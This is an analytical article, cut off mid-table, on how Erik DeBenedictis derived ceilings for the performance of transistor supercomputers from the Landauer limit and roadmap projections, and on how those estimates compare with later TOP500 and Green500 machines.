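# Expert estimates of achievable computing performance and how well they have forecast real hardware

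## Ideal, achievable and realised performance

An estimate of achievable computing performance is a judgement of how fast an unbuilt computer could run. The estimator usually starts from an ideal figure, such as a limit of physics or the top speed of a chip, and divides it step by step to allow for errors, overheads and losses, which engineers call derating. Laboratories use such estimates to argue for or against new lines of research, and forecasters of artificial intelligence have used them to predict how much computing AI will have and what it will cost. The best documented case is the work of Erik DeBenedictis, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, who asked in 2004 and 2005 how far ordinary transistors could take a supercomputer with a budget of $100 million. His estimates can now be compared with the machines built in the two decades since.

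Here, ideal performance is the figure before any derating. Achievable performance is what the estimator expects a buildable machine to deliver after derating. Realised performance is what someone has measured on an existing machine.

### Operations, formats and energy

Supercomputer speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in a kind of scientific notation (a string of digits and an exponent). Each prefix is a thousand times the one before: tera- is 10¹², peta- 10¹⁵, exa- 10¹⁸ and zetta- 10²¹.

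The amount of work in a FLOP depends on the length of the numbers. Scientific computing mostly uses 64 bits (FP64), while AI can use 16, 8 or even 4 (FP16, FP8, FP4). Shorter numbers save more circuitry than the bit counts suggest, and *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game* (DeBenedictis, 2004) explains why. An FP64 multiplier contains a grid of 53 by 53 cells, one for each pair of significant binary digits in the two numbers, and each cell takes about a dozen logic gates, the elementary AND and OR circuits of a chip. The circuitry therefore grows with the square of the number of digits. FP16 has only 11 significant binary digits, which shrinks the grid from 2,809 cells to 121.

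The reported speed of Lux, a machine that the chipmaker AMD developed with the US Department of Energy, depends heavily on the number format. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, gives it as 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64, 20 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4. The FP4 figure is about 126 times the FP64 figure for the same hardware, so a speed reported without its format is close to useless for comparison.

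Performance can also be measured against energy use. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals operations per joule, and its inverse is the energy per operation. Kairos, a small supercomputer at the University of Toulouse, delivers 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt in FP64, according to TOP500 (2026), the project that ranks the world's supercomputers. That is 73 billion operations per joule, or 13.6 picojoules (1.36 × 10⁻¹¹ joules) per operation. At that rate, a machine running at one exaFLOP/s would need 13.6 megawatts. Efficiency tends to fall as machines grow, however, and JUPITER Booster in Germany, which uses the same chips, draws 15.8 megawatts at 1.000 exaFLOP/s in the June 2026 list of TOP500 (2026).

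One can also estimate the energy of a FLOP from the switching energy of logic gates. Frank (2004), in *Reversible Computing*, took 0.1 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁶ joules) as the typical energy of one switching event at the time and assumed 100,000 logic operations per FLOP. That gives 10 picojoules per FLOP, so a one-megawatt machine could do 100 petaFLOP/s. Red Storm, the supercomputer that Sandia was then acquiring, had a contract speed of 40 teraFLOP/s. DeBenedictis, who used it as a yardstick in his slides, assumed it would draw 2 megawatts at the wall, which is 50,000 picojoules per operation, or 5,000 times Frank's figure. Frank's estimate covers switching in the logic and leaves out nearly everything else a computer uses power for. Estimators derate their figures because of gaps this large.

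### Where the ideal comes from

The most remote starting point is a limit of physics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat, and DeBenedictis retells the argument with a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit. Treat the flip-flop and the silicon around it as one physical system. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the number of states the system could be in. Say the surroundings have W′ possible states. While the bit is unknown, the whole has 2W′: W′ with the bit at 0, and another W′ with the bit at 1. Now force the bit to 0. Only W′ states remain, and the entropy has dropped by

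k ln(2W′) − k ln(W′) = k ln 2.

Total entropy cannot fall, so the difference has to turn up somewhere else as heat, and at absolute temperature T that heat is at least kT ln 2. This is the Landauer limit. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin,

- kT = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules;
- kT ln 2 ≈ 0.693 × 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules;
- one watt therefore pays for at most 1 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

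Ordinary gates are subject to the limit because they lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three different input pairs, so the input can't always be recovered from the output.

DeBenedictis pointed out in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (Muehlhauser, 2014) that Landauer proposed his bound only for irreversible operations of this kind. Reversible logic is in principle not subject to it. For irreversible logic, the practical floor is higher than the bound, because heat makes electrons jitter with an energy of about kT and a signal that weak would be lost in the noise. DeBenedictis estimated that a machine would need about 100 kT per gate operation to run for ten years without a single gate error, and Frank arrives at about the same figure. At that energy, one watt supports about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ gate operations per second.

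To convert from gates to FLOPs, DeBenedictis assumed that an FP64 operation uses as much energy as 20,000 gates switching. That gives 2 million kT per FLOP, or about 120 teraFLOP/s per watt, some 1,600 times what Kairos delivers. Frank's figure from the same year was 100,000 gates, five times as many, which is a large gap for what seems a simple count. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since DeBenedictis also counted about 100,000 gates in a floating-point unit but assumed that only some of them switch.

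A machine's theoretical peak is a far more modest ideal. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as the number of additions and multiplications a processor can finish in one clock cycle, multiplied by the clock rate, so it can be calculated without running a program. An Intel Itanium 2 at 1.5 gigahertz finishes four operations per cycle, which gives a peak of 6 gigaFLOP/s. The peak of LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the current ranking, implies 128 operations per cycle in each of its 13.8 million cores. Peak is an upper bound for one particular design, and it already reflects the compromises its designers made so that the chip could be manufactured. Dividing a peak by ten therefore expresses a very different degree of caution from dividing the Landauer limit by ten.

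Some estimators start instead from a roadmap target, a number that an industry has set itself. The main roadmap here is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). As DeBenedictis describes it, the ITRS began as a simple exponential projection of several hundred chip properties, about a dozen years ahead. Teams of experts then checked the values against research results and manufacturing methods and coloured them white where a manufacturable solution existed, yellow where one was known, and red where nobody knew of one. All but one of the roadmap values in his 2004 study were red. He did not think this disqualified them, because so much of the economy depended on continued progress that he expected plenty of money to be available to close the gaps.

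### What derating means

In ordinary engineering, derating a part means running it below its rated maximum so that it lasts. NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, a guideline for spacecraft electronics, gives typical limits of 60% of rated voltage for a capacitor and 50% of rated power for a semiconductor device. The designer chooses the derating factor and builds the circuit to meet it.

DeBenedictis extended the term "derating" to machines that had not been built. His 2005 slides include a derating of 20,000 to convert logic operations into floating-point operations, and another of 4 for manufacturing margin. A factor like the 20,000 is an estimate of losses rather than a choice, so it can be wrong.

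Suppose a new kind of switch would let a one-megawatt machine do 1,000 petaFLOP/s if all its energy went into arithmetic.

| Derating step | Divide by | Who vouches for it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling and power supplies take half the electricity | 2 | Meter readings from existing machines | 500 petaFLOP/s |
| Moving data takes four-fifths of the rest | 5 | Circuit simulations | 100 petaFLOP/s |
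| Chips vary, so all of them need a safety margin | 4 | The estimator's own judgement | 25 petaFLOP/s |

The achievable performance is 25 petaFLOP/s, a fortieth of the ideal. The column giving the source of each factor deserves close attention, because a guess affects the product as much as a measurement does. So do any factors missing from the table. If real programs would keep the arithmetic units busy only a third of the time and the estimator never considered this, the estimator has in effect set that factor to 1.

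A forecaster can instead extrapolate a trend by plotting the speeds of past machines and extending the line. The advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to work out where losses arise, since past speeds already reflect them, but the plot doesn't explain why the trend should continue. A target, by contrast, is a decision about where to put effort, and it can fail because people change their minds.

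The ITRS was an extrapolation that experts checked and then adopted as a goal. Its 2005 edition projected that processors would run at 28.4 gigahertz in 2014, but when DeBenedictis looked up what was on sale that year for his interview with Muehlhauser, he found 4.0 gigahertz. To limit power consumption, the industry had put several processor cores on each chip and let the clock rate stall. Computing kept getting cheaper without faster clocks. A derated estimate that takes its starting values from a roadmap risks inheriting such errors, however careful its own steps are.

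### "Could reach" and "will reach by"

"This technology could reach 25 petaFLOP/s in one megawatt" is a conditional claim, while "A one-megawatt machine will reach 25 petaFLOP/s by 2015" is a dated forecast. People often confuse the two, but they need to be scored differently.

The dated forecast can be checked against the hardware that exists in 2015. The conditional estimate has no deadline, but it applies only under certain conditions, such as the kind of transistor, the power budget and the number format. If a machine that meets them runs at 100 petaFLOP/s, the estimate was too low. A machine that exceeds the estimate by using FP16 or ten times the power does not refute it, because it breaks those conditions. If the best machine in the world reaches only 5 petaFLOP/s, that is much weaker evidence that the estimate was too high, because perhaps nobody funded a serious attempt. Conditional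 estimates are therefore easier to prove too low than too high.

DeBenedictis has made both conditional estimates and dated forecasts. His 2005 estimate for the $100 million machine, in *Reversible Logic for Supercomputing*, is essentially conditional, because he was looking for the performance level above which irreversible logic would no longer work and reversible logic would be needed. In 2014 he gave Muehlhauser dated forecasts that can be checked against real hardware. Logic then used about 50,000 kT per operation, including wiring, and he expected about 10,000 kT within ten years and 2,000 kT by 2030. That would be a 25-fold gain over a period in which he thought people would be counting on ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold gain.

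A conditional estimate is harder to distinguish from a forecast when it uses roadmap values for specific years. The smallest transistors in the 2004 study were those the ITRS expected in 2016, so a reader could reasonably infer a date for the result.

### The public record

The longest public series on realised performance is the TOP500, which has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which the machine solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns (one where hardly any coefficient is zero). TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* gives the rules, which set the work at ⅔n³ FP64 operations plus smaller terms. The score is that count divided by the running time. A system with ten million unknowns takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which LineShine would finish in about five minutes at its listed speed.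 The rules ban methods that multiply matrices in fewer steps, solve the system in a shorter number format and then refine the answer, or imitate FP64 with integer arithmetic. These methods would let a team claim credit for FP64 operations that its machine never did.

The list gives the measured speed (Rmax) and the theoretical peak (Rpeak). Some machines also have a score on a second test, HPCG, which solves a sparse system of equations, meaning one where most coefficients are zero. Processors running this test spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. The figures below, in petaFLOP/s, come from the June 2026 list and TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

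| Machine | Theoretical peak | HPL | HPL as share of peak | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% | 5.6 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.0 |

El Capitan has a higher peak speed than LineShine but a lower measured speed, so which machine is faster depends on which figure is used. HPL is also a lenient test, because the problem is very regular and the team running it may choose the problem size and tune the software. On HPCG, the first four machines deliver about 1% of their HPL speed or less, and Fugaku nearly matches El Capitan despite having a quarter of its HPL score. "Achievable" means little until the estimator names the workload. AI developers use the term "utilisation" for the share of peak that useful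 work gets, which HPL does not measure.

The Green500 ranks the same machines by HPL speed per watt. Kairos has led it since late 2025, though it ranked only 446th for speed in June 2026. TOP500 warns that small systems have an advantage in the efficiency ranking. The figures are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The table lists Kairos at 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, but its listed speed of 3.05 petaFLOP/s and power of 46 kilowatts give 66, so the efficiency presumably comes from a separate measurement. Differences of ten per cent in this ranking are therefore too small to be meaningful.

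Neither list covers price, and short number formats appear only in a separate test, HPL-MxP, on which LineShine reaches 7.92 exaFLOP/s. The more serious gap is that some owners never submit results for their machines. Five large US cloud companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 figure cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), and most of that computing is not listed. In November 2026 TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and an unchanged top ten. Shilov (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that the ten most efficient machines had not changed since June either, with AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. The accelerators in all ten, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, were released by 2023, so comparing an old estimate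 with the 2026 efficiency ranking tests it against hardware about three years old.

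## The 2005 derating of a $100 million supercomputer, step by step

DeBenedictis estimated the maximum performance of irreversible logic to make the case for funding research into reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits. Developing reversible logic would take a long and expensive programme, and nobody would pay for one if ordinary transistors could eventually do the same work. He therefore also needed to identify important problems that require more performance than this limit allows. If he had set the limit too low, a critic could have dismissed the whole case by pointing to better transistors. This gave him good reason to estimate high, and he describes his figures as upper bounds.

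The machine he imagined was Red Storm with better chips. Red Storm cost about $100 million and drew 2 megawatts at the wall, of which 750 kilowatts reached the processor chips. Power converters, communication between processors, input and output, and fans used the rest. He left out air conditioning. He assumed that $100 million would still buy about 750 kilowatts of working logic, however much the chips changed. The drop from 2 megawatts to 750 kilowatts is itself a derating step, by a factor of 2.7, but his chart has no row for it.

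The chart's upper estimate starts from the Landauer limit and divides down. Its lower estimate is Red Storm's contract speed multiplied by the improvements that he and the industry expected. There is a gap between the two estimates, and the ceiling for a transistor supercomputer lies somewhere in it.

| Step | Factor | Custom logic | Microprocessors | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit for 750 kW | start | 2 × 10²⁶ logic operations/s | | "Esteemed physicists" |
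| Logic operations per FP64 operation | ÷ 20,000 | 10 zettaFLOP/s | | Engineering data |
| Manufacturing margin | ÷ 4 | 2.5 zettaFLOP/s | 20 exaFLOP/s | Author's estimate |
| Thermal noise | ÷ 100 | 25 exaFLOP/s | 200 petaFLOP/s | Lack of energy recovery circuitry |
| *Gap* | *about 6* | | | *Uncertainty* |
| Better devices after 2016 | × 4 | 4 exaFLOP/s | 32 petaFLOP/s | Author's estimate |
| ITRS progress to 22 nm by 2016 | × 100 | 1 exaFLOP/s | 8 petaFLOP/s | ITRS committee of experts |
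| Lower supply voltage | × 2 | | 80 teraFLOP/s | ITRS committee of experts |
| Red Storm | start | | 40 teraFLOP/s | Red Storm contract |

The chart's upper rows are read downward and its lower rows upward. The two columns differ by a factor of 125. The last column is DeBenedictis's own and makes the chart unusually easy to check, though some of the labels overstate the strength of the reasoning behind them.

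### From logic operations to floating point

Dividing 750 kilowatts by kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ erasures per second, compared with 2 × 10²⁶ on the chart. His slides from the period assume chips running at 60 °C, which lowers the result to 2.4 × 10²⁶, and the remaining difference is rounding. The total difference of about a quarter is small compared with the derating steps, which are factors of 100 and 20,000.

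The 20,000 is the largest step in the chart, and DeBenedictis explains it in the March 2004 report *Taking ASCI Supercomputing to the End Game*. He estimates that the grid of cells in an FP64 multiplier takes about 25,000 gates. An adder is about as large, because it needs complicated circuits to line up the two numbers before adding them, so the two units together take about 50,000. Full compliance with the industry standard for floating point often doubles the count again, to 100,000, because the hardware must also handle special cases such as results that are not numbers.

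Then he assumes that one operation uses the energy of 20,000 gates switching. He offers no measurement or simulation to show that only one gate in five switches. In the 2005 paper's design tables, the floating-point unit has only 25,000 gates but the energy figure is still based on 20,000 switching, so four-fifths of the gates would now have to switch. The label "engineering data" overstates the evidence for this assumption. Frank's figure of 100,000 operations per FLOP would have lowered every result on the downward path by a factor of five.

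### The margin of four

Reaching 10 zettaFLOP/s would require every gate to work perfectly using the least energy physically possible. DeBenedictis divides this speed by four to allow for noise margin, variation between devices and other losses, and admits, "I cannot cite any source of authority."

Some margin is easy to justify. His 2004 report lists practical effects that weaken a signal before it reaches the next transistor or make that transistor harder to drive correctly. Long wires lose some of the signal, manufactured transistors vary slightly in size and switching threshold, other circuits add noise, and some parts of a chip run hot. A designer has to supply every gate with enough energy for the worst one, so the others use more than they need. But he never assigns a number to any of these effects, so the figure of four does not come from adding them up.

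*Completing the Journey of Moore's Law*, a talk at the University of Illinois in May 2004 (DeBenedictis, 2004), uses the same margin of four in its main chart but a margin of ten in a backup slide. That slide starts from 100 teraFLOP/s per watt, which already allows for thermal noise, and gives 10 teraFLOP/s per watt as "more realistic" after engineering losses. With a margin of ten, the 2005 ceilings would fall from 25 to 10 exaFLOP/s for custom logic and from 200 to 80 petaFLOP/s for microprocessors.

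### Thermal noise

The division by 100 has the firmest basis in physics. An ordinary CMOS gate represents a bit by putting charge on a very small capacitor, which takes ½CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. The Landauer limit, kT ln 2, is only the minimum energy that must be lost. In principle, a circuit could use a strong signal, recover nearly all of its energy and lose little more than that minimum. CMOS recovers none of it, which the chart lists as "Lack of energy recovery circuitry". All of the signal's energy turns into heat once the bit is no longer needed, so the amount of heat depends on how strong the signal has to be.

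A logic gate's signal energy must be well above the thermal noise of electrons, which stays at about kT while the signal weakens as transistors shrink. The chance that noise flips a gate is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the signal energy. The 2005 chart uses a target error rate of 10⁻³⁰, which requires a signal energy of about 70 kT, or about 100 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 (about 0.7 kT).

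The error rate has to be this low because these machines perform so many operations. Under the standard in DeBenedictis's 2004 report, a computer needs replacing if its logic makes a spontaneous error. A machine running at 100 exaFLOP/s for ten years, with 20,000 gate operations per FLOP, would therefore have to make fewer than one error in 7 × 10³² operations. The 2005 target is looser. At 25 exaFLOP/s, the machine performs 5 × 10²³ gate operations per second, so an error rate of 10⁻³⁰ means one error about every 23 days.

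Fixing this takes little extra energy because the error rate falls exponentially as energy rises. Ten error-free years at 25 exaFLOP/s would need about 74 kT instead of 70, which is 6% more energy for a machine that is more than a hundred times as reliable. An error rate of 10⁻⁴⁵ would take only about 104 kT. An estimator can therefore be badly wrong about how much reliability users want and still get the noise step nearly right, whereas any error in the 20,000 or the four carries through in full to the final estimate.

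Cooling the machine doesn't get around the limit, even though thermal noise falls with temperature. DeBenedictis (2008) explains why in a later talk, *Issues in the Future of Computing*. Cooling the chips from 300 kelvin to 3 kelvin cuts the minimum switching energy a hundredfold, but an ideal refrigerator then needs 99 watts to remove each watt of heat, so total energy use is unchanged. Real refrigerators reach less than 20% of the ideal efficiency, which makes the total about five times higher than without cooling.

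The 2004 report also considers building a reliable computer out of unreliable gates, an idea that John von Neumann analysed in the 1950s. His scheme replaces single gates and wires with bundles, so that the computer can tolerate a few failures. DeBenedictis rejected it because the extra copies appeared to increase power consumption. He left errors from cosmic rays out of the estimate, though he conceded that, to be consistent, they needed a solution too.

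### Why there are two columns

The figure of 25 exaFLOP/s is for a machine made almost entirely of floating-point units. DeBenedictis's example is a radar signal processor, which does one kind of calculation very well. Scientists want to write programs in languages like Fortran and C++, which requires a microprocessor with circuits that fetch and decode instructions, track the program's position and hold recently used data in a cache. These circuits use power without adding to the FLOP count.

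He estimates that about 1% of a microprocessor's power goes into floating-point units, and shows the penalty in the chart as 125 to 1. This is the second-largest factor on the downward path, but it has no entry in the authority column because it runs between the columns rather than down them. The Illinois slides give its source as a presentation by the computer architect Bill Dally at a 2004 meeting of the government's supercomputing programme.

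DeBenedictis did not want to decide whether future supercomputers should be flexible or efficient, so he kept both columns. He advised programmers to look at the microprocessor figures and hardware designers to aim for the figures in the other column by building the behaviour they need directly into circuits. Some designs of the time fell between the two, such as processors inside memory chips and IBM's Blue Gene, and he thought they had combined flexibility and efficiency with varying success.

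The division also applies to the lower half of the chart. Red Storm used microprocessors, so the projection from it belongs in the right-hand column. The custom-logic figures of 1 and 4 exaFLOP/s are the microprocessor figures multiplied by 125. If the true penalty were 50, the microprocessor ceiling would rise from 200 to 500 petaFLOP/s, and the industry-based figure for custom logic would fall from 4 to 1.6 exaFLOP/s. The 25 exaFLOP/s and 32 petaFLOP/s figures would not change, since neither depends on the penalty.

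### Up from Red Storm

The lower path is based on the semiconductor industry's own forecast, the ITRS. DeBenedictis took a factor of 200 from it for the period to 2016, and his chart splits this into a factor of two for lower supply voltage and a factor of 100 for smaller transistors. Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage by about 30% halves the energy. The factor of 100 matches the expected fall in signal energy from about 100,000 times thermal noise in 2004 to about 1,000 times in 2016, when the smallest features on a chip were expected to measure 22 nanometres. At that rate, signal energy would halve every 1.8 years.

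The voltage step may not belong there as well. The roadmap's figure for switching energy, which DeBenedictis reproduced in 2004, is a capacitance multiplied by the square of the supply voltage, so it already includes any saving from lower voltage. If he derived the 100 from that figure, he counted at least part of the voltage saving twice. He doesn't show how he separated the voltage saving from the 100.

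A backup slide from the Illinois talk describes a hypothetical successor to Red Storm that is 200 times as fast. Red Storm had 10,000 nodes running at 2 gigahertz, each performing 4 gigaFLOP/s. The successor has 200,000 nodes running at 20 gigahertz, each performing 40 gigaFLOP/s, and still draws 2 megawatts. With twenty times as many nodes, each ten times as fast, it reaches 8 petaFLOP/s. The tenfold gain per node comes entirely from the clock rate, which in reality stalled.

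In a 2008 talk, DeBenedictis demonstrated the spreadsheet that the roadmap committee used to produce such numbers. Its columns are years and its rows are more than a hundred properties of a transistor. Experts enter some of the values, assuming that particular innovations will reach production in particular years, and the spreadsheet calculates others. The target for processor speed is an exponential curve, and the committee adjusted the inputs by hand until the result followed it smoothly, so the experts were partly working backwards from the target. The speed model counts ten gate delays plus 30% for the circuits that hold intermediate results, with no allowance for delay in the wires. In his view, the committee used its freedom to keep Moore's Law smooth rather than to find the best computers.

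The final factor of four is his own assumption. The roadmap ended in 2016 but did not forecast an end to progress, so he assumed that transistors would improve at least another fourfold before they stopped evolving. The noise argument makes this plausible, because if gates in 2016 had signals of 1,000 kT and needed only about 100 kT, there was room for a tenfold improvement. The extra factor of four brings a microprocessor machine to 32 petaFLOP/s.

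### The gap of six

The downward path ends at 200 petaFLOP/s and the upward path at 32 petaFLOP/s, a ratio of 6.25. The custom-logic column has the same ratio, between 25 and 4 exaFLOP/s, because both columns use the same penalty of 125. DeBenedictis could have closed the gap by choosing a larger factor for better devices or a larger manufacturing margin, since both were guesses. He left it open, "acknowledging our inability to predict the future with confidence", and expected the engineering of future devices to determine where in the range the real limit would fall.

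The Landauer limit is a factor of 5 × 10¹² above Red Storm. The two steps he labels as his own estimates account for a factor of 16, and the gap between the two paths for another 6, so open guesswork covers a factor of about 100, or two of the nearly thirteen orders of magnitude. This is a good result for an estimate that begins with the entropy of a flip-flop. The two paths rely on mostly separate sources, so they could easily have missed each other by a factor of a thousand, or crossed, which would have meant the industry was planning to exceed the limit.

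The downward path can be tested without forecasting, because it should give the right speed for Red Storm. In an undated version of *Completing the Journey of Moore's Law*, DeBenedictis puts Red Storm's signals at 100,000 times thermal noise. At that energy, 750 kilowatts supports 1.8 × 10²¹ gate operations per second. Dividing by 20,000, by 4 and by 125 gives roughly 180 teraFLOP/s, about 4.5 times the contract speed of 40 teraFLOP/s.

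So the chain was already too optimistic by a factor of about 4.5 for a machine he knew intimately. This mismatch probably explains most of the sixfold gap, much more than uncertainty about later technology does. Using Frank's 100,000 gate operations per FLOP would lower the prediction to 36 teraFLOP/s, which is almost exactly right, but that may be luck. The energy needed to charge the wires between gates, or a microprocessor penalty larger than 125, could also explain the difference. If the missing factor also applied to future machines, the ceiling for microprocessors would be about 45 petaFLOP/s instead of 200, not far above the 32 he reached from below.

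### How the estimate changed between drafts

DeBenedictis presented versions of the chart for a year before the paper appeared. *Beyond Petascale Computing* (DeBenedictis and Camp, 2004), a conference talk he gave with Sandia's director of computation, used a version that skips the Landauer limit and starts from gates that use 80 kT per operation.

| | May 2004 talk | September 2004 talk | 2005 paper |
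|---|---|---|---|
| Power reaching the chips | 500 kW | 750 kW | 750 kW |
| Starting figure, operations/s | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Noise factor | 150 | included in the start | 100 |
| Energy per gate operation | 100 kT | 80 kT | 70 kT |
| Manufacturing margin | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ceiling, custom logic | 25 exaFLOP/s | 25 exaFLOP/s | 25 exaFLOP/s |
| Ceiling, microprocessors | 200 petaFLOP/s | 200 petaFLOP/s | 200 petaFLOP/s |

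The change in the noise factor from 150 to 100 is smaller than it looks. In May he asked for an error rate of e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which takes 100 kT. That is 144 in units of kT ln 2, which he rounded up to 150. The later versions accept a higher error rate.

The power rose by half and the noise factor fell by a third between drafts. Both changes should have raised the ceilings, but they stayed the same because the arithmetic in the May version is wrong. At 300 kelvin, 500 kilowatts is enough for 1.7 × 10²⁶ erasures per second. The slide's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁶ is about right for 750 kilowatts, so he may have changed one number and not the other. The May version then divides 12.5 zettaFLOP/s by 150 and gets 100 exaFLOP/s, but the correct result is 83. With correct arithmetic, the May inputs give about 15 exaFLOP/s for custom logic and 116 petaFLOP/s for microprocessors. The September and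 2005 figures follow from their inputs. The correctly calculated estimate rose by about 70% between drafts, so the constant result was not a sign of robustness.

Other statements from the same period help show how precisely he meant the numbers. The abstract of his conference paper *Will Moores law be sufficient?* (2004) gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for mature transistor machines and converts this to 100 petaFLOP/s to 10 exaFLOP/s, although 10¹⁶ is 10 petaFLOP/s. The programme of *The Path to Extreme Supercomputing* (2004), the Santa Fe workshop from which the 2005 paper grew, puts the limit in the "low Exaflops" for the best hardware and the "mid Petaflops" for microprocessors. Less than two weeks after presenting the paper, DeBenedictis (2005), in *Petaflops, Exaflops, and Zettaflops for Science and Defense*, gave ranges of about 30 to 200 petaFLOP/s for microprocessors and 4 to 25 exaFLOP/s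 for advanced architectures. These ranges are the fairest short summary of the chart because they keep the gap between the two kinds of hardware. By October, DeBenedictis (2005), in *Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing*, was placing the "phase change" at a round 100 petaFLOP/s for a $100 million machine.

In his 2008 talk, he gave the same 200 petaFLOP/s as the limit of CMOS at 2 megawatts, but justified it differently. He now attributed it to the ITRS roadmap, with voltages and other settings chosen to suit climate simulation rather than to keep Moore's Law on course. In 2005 he had derived only 8 petaFLOP/s from the roadmap, or 32 with an extra factor of his own.

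### The problems above the threshold

DeBenedictis then needed a problem well beyond his ceiling of 200 petaFLOP/s for microprocessors. If the problem needed only slightly more, a critic could answer that custom CMOS hardware would solve it with less risk than an untried kind of logic. Mapping the Earth's interior from existing earthquake recordings would take about 1 exaFLOP/s, which custom CMOS could also deliver. He chose climate simulation, which a group of climate modellers had estimated would need 1 zettaFLOP/s, or 40 times his ceiling for custom logic and 5,000 times his ceiling for microprocessors. In their September talk, DeBenedictis and Camp had rounded these ratios up to 100 and 10,000 and concluded that a zettaFLOP/s machine made of ordinary microprocessors would cost a trillion dollars and need ten Hoover Dams to power it.

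The modellers had also arrived at their figure by multiplying factors. They started from about 10 gigaFLOP/s of computing in use and multiplied it by 10,000 for finer spatial resolution, 100 for processes missing from the models, 100 for better treatment of the existing ones, 100 for longer simulated periods and 10 for repeated runs. The resolution factor ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, and DeBenedictis used the middle. At the low end, the requirement falls to 100 exaFLOP/s, only four times what he thought custom transistors might reach, and the case for reversible logic is much weaker.

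He then used a program to search for a reversible machine that could run the simulation. The machine operates at 60 kelvin and uses quantum-dot cellular automata, in which pairs of molecules replace transistors. The design reaches 325 exaFLOP/s, 13 times the CMOS ceiling, and its active components draw 742 kilowatts, practically the same chip power as CMOS. But refrigeration raises its total consumption to 7.4 megawatts, compared with the 2 megawatts he allowed for CMOS, so its performance per watt of total power is about 3.5 times that of CMOS.

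## How the 2005 estimate and its roadmap compare with later machines

DeBenedictis's microprocessor column gives three performance levels to compare with later machines: 8 petaFLOP/s by 2016, 32 petaFLOP/s after that with better transistors, and a ceiling of 200 petaFLOP/s. All three are for FP64 arithmetic with a total power draw of 2 megawatts, of which the chips use 750 kilowatts.

### Two megawatts at the wall

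One way to score the levels is to calculate what the most efficient machine on a Green500 list would deliver if scaled to 2 megawatts. At that size, each gigaFLOP/s per watt gives 2 petaFLOP/s. The figures in the last column below are calculated this way because nobody built these machines at that size.

| Green500 list | Leader | Main chips | GigaFLOP/s per watt | Scaled to 2 MW (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
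| November 2013 | TSUBAME-KFC (Japan) | Nvidia graphics processors | 4.50 | 9 petaFLOP/s |
| November 2016 | DGX SaturnV (US) | Nvidia graphics processors | 9.46 | 19 petaFLOP/s |
| November 2017 | Shoubu system B (Japan) | PEZY many-core accelerators | 17.0 | 34 petaFLOP/s |
| November 2025 | Kairos (France) | Nvidia GH200 | 73.28 | 147 petaFLOP/s |

Scaled to 2 megawatts, the most energy-efficient supercomputers would have passed 8 petaFLOP/s in 2013, three years earlier than the roadmap projected, and 32 petaFLOP/s in late 2017. They have not passed 200 petaFLOP/s, which would take 100 gigaFLOP/s per watt. TOP500 (2025) listed Kairos as the new efficiency leader at 73 gigaFLOP/s per watt, and ITPro reported that it was still in first place in November 2026.

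The figure of 147 petaFLOP/s is somewhat high. Kairos draws only 46 kilowatts, so scaling it to 2 megawatts multiplies its power by 43, and larger machines with the same chips are less efficient. ROMEO-2025 gets 70.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt at 160 kilowatts, and JUPITER Booster gets 63.3 at 15.8 megawatts. Interpolating between those two on a logarithmic scale gives about 67 gigaFLOP/s per watt at 2 megawatts, or 133 petaFLOP/s. Scaling up Kairos's listed speed and power to 2 megawatts gives 132 petaFLOP/s.

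The result doesn't depend on which machine is chosen. At the speeds and power draws that Shilov reports for the five exascale machines, 2 megawatts would support 127 petaFLOP/s on JUPITER Booster, 122 on El Capitan, 110 on Frontier, 104 on LineShine and 52 on Aurora. All five figures are between 32 and 200 petaFLOP/s. LineShine is the most direct test of the microprocessor column because it has no accelerators.

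Progress towards the ceiling has almost stopped. The highest efficiency rose more than sixfold between November 2016 and June 2022, when a test system for Frontier reached 62.7 gigaFLOP/s per watt, but it has risen only 17% since. JEDI, the German prototype that TOP500 ranked first for efficiency in November 2024, came within 1% of Kairos's efficiency using the same chips.

### 750 kilowatts in the chips

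The 200 petaFLOP/s ceiling was derived from the power that reaches the chips, so a chip-level test follows that derivation more closely. The table shows 750 kilowatts divided by the manufacturer's rated power for one accelerator, multiplied by the accelerator's rated FP64 peak.

| Accelerator | FP64 peak, teraFLOP/s | Rated power | Number in 750 kW | Combined peak (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
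| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 67 | 700 W | 1,071 | 72 petaFLOP/s |
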